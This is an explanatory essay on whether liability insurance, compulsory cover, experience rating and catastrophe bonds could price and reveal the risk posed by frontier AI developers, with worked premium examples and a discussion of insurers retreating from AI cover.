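An insurer that covers a developer's losses has to price that developer's risk. The core of the premium is the chance of a claim multiplied by its expected size, and the insurer adds an amount for costs and profit. For a policy that pays $1 billion after a serious incident, the core premium would be $5 million a year for a developer with a 0.5% annual chance of one, $20 million at 2% and $80 million at 8%. A hospital that could see those prices would get the same information as it would from three grades, and the riskiest developers could save $60 million a year by reducing their risk to 2%.

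A premium would also be harder to skew in a developer's favour than an auditor's grade. If an insurer charged a developer with an 8% annual risk of a serious incident as if the risk were 2%, it would lose $60 million a year on average, whereas a lenient auditor loses little directly. The Institute for Law and AI (LawAI) mainly argues for compulsory insurance on the grounds that insurers would be risking their own capital on their judgement. A premium could still be wrong for years, because a developer with an 8% annual risk has about a two-in-three chance of going five years without a serious incident.

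Compulsion matters because safer developers might otherwise go uninsured. If the insurer couldn't tell the six developers apart, it would have to charge each of them $35 million, based on their average risk. The two safest would rather do without insurance at that price. If they left, the price for the rest would rise to $50 million, and the two at 2% would drop out as well. A law could keep all six insured, but it wouldn't help the insurer tell them apart. They would all pay the same premium, so no one could learn from it which developers were safer, and developers might take less care because someone else would pay for their accidents.

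Insurers in other markets often solve this with experience rating, which sets a customer's premium partly by its own past claims. This works well for a company with hundreds of delivery vans, because it has accidents every month, but it would hardly work for the six developers. An insurer that started with an estimate of 3.5% for each developer should lower it to 3.4% after one year without a claim and to 2.5% after ten. Every developer without a claim would get the same reduction. The estimate for a developer that had an incident in the first year would rise to 6.5%, so premiums would start to differ only after the harm had happened.

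Insurers can also inspect customers and set conditions. The Institute for Law and AI gives the example of fire insurance. Fireproofing a house also protects the neighbours, a benefit the owner has no reason to count but an insurer covering the whole street does. According to the institute, insurance improves care mainly where customers had too little reason to be careful. This may well be true of AI developers, whose accidents could hurt people they have no dealings with.

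Insurance against cyberattacks is a less encouraging example. *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, says that this market took about 20 years to mature and never developed a way to verify customers' security. Insurers could price the risk but do little to reduce it. Such a price may be right on average but still a poor guide to any one company's risk.

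### What the price leaves out

A liability premium reflects only the harm a developer would have to pay for. The Institute for Law and AI's *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* (2025), a set of comments on a state policy report, argues that liability "scales automatically with the risk" and leaves each company to find the cheapest precautions. But according to an article in Noema magazine, a developer is generally liable under current American law only if it skipped a well-established precaution that would have prevented the harm. Few such precautions exist for frontier AI, so premiums may leave out much of the risk.

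Certificates could distort the premium further. If a certificate helps in court, as in Connecticut's pilot, the developer's insurer would expect to pay out less and could lower the premium, even if the models were no safer. Someone who saw premiums fall for every certified developer might wrongly conclude that certification had made the models safer.

Every policy also has a limit. Suppose two developers each have a 2% chance of an incident in a given year, but an incident would cause $1 billion of damage at one and $100 billion at the other. The expected harm is $20 million a year for the first and $2 billion for the second, but both have a core premium of $20 million on a policy that pays at most $1 billion. Raising the limit would help only up to the amount the insurer or the developer could pay. No private insurer has enough capital to cover the worst outcomes people fear from AI.

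Trout (2024) proposes a government scheme for losses of that size. Developers of models above a certain size would have to join and pay a fee for each training run. He suggests basing the fee on the computing power the run uses. Developers would then pay more for more powerful models, but two developers that used the same amount of computing power would pay the same fee, however different their safeguards.

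Catastrophe bonds might reveal more. As AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* explains, investors put up money that a separate company holds in safe assets, and the developer pays them regular interest. If a defined catastrophe happens, the investors' money goes towards the damage. A law could require every frontier developer to issue such bonds, much as nuclear plants and offshore drillers are required to have cover. If investors stood to lose everything in a catastrophe and wanted four percentage points more interest than a safe bond pays, that would imply they thought the yearly chance of a catastrophe was about 4% at most. Their estimate would probably be lower, because some of the extra interest would be payment for bearing the risk. Trading would update the figure daily, but investors would still have only the evidence that developers and auditors gave them.

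### Insurers are pulling back

Few insurance prices are available so far. CSIS says insurers are retreating from AI, mainly because they can't see which models their customers use, what they use them for, or whether the promised controls exist. Tech Policy Press cites a Financial Times report that AIG, Great American and WR Berkley had asked for government permission to limit what they would pay for mistakes by AI agents and chatbots. Another insurer told the newspaper that the technology was too much of a "black box". Brundage and colleagues want governments to approve or reject such requests quickly, and to require explicit AI cover when they buy from frontier developers.

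Much of this retreat concerns businesses that use AI rather than the few that develop it. If insurers returned to covering those businesses, they could use the claims to compare developers. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 hospitals that use one developer's system and 1,000 similar hospitals that use another's, and in one year receives 50 AI-related claims from the first group and 80 from the second. If the two systems were equally reliable, chance would produce a gap that large less than 1% of the time. The insurer could then charge the second group more, and other hospitals could consider the price difference when choosing a supplier. Most of the claims would be for everyday errors, such as a wrong dose or a lost record, so a developer whose system led to fewer claims could still pose a greater risk of catastrophe.
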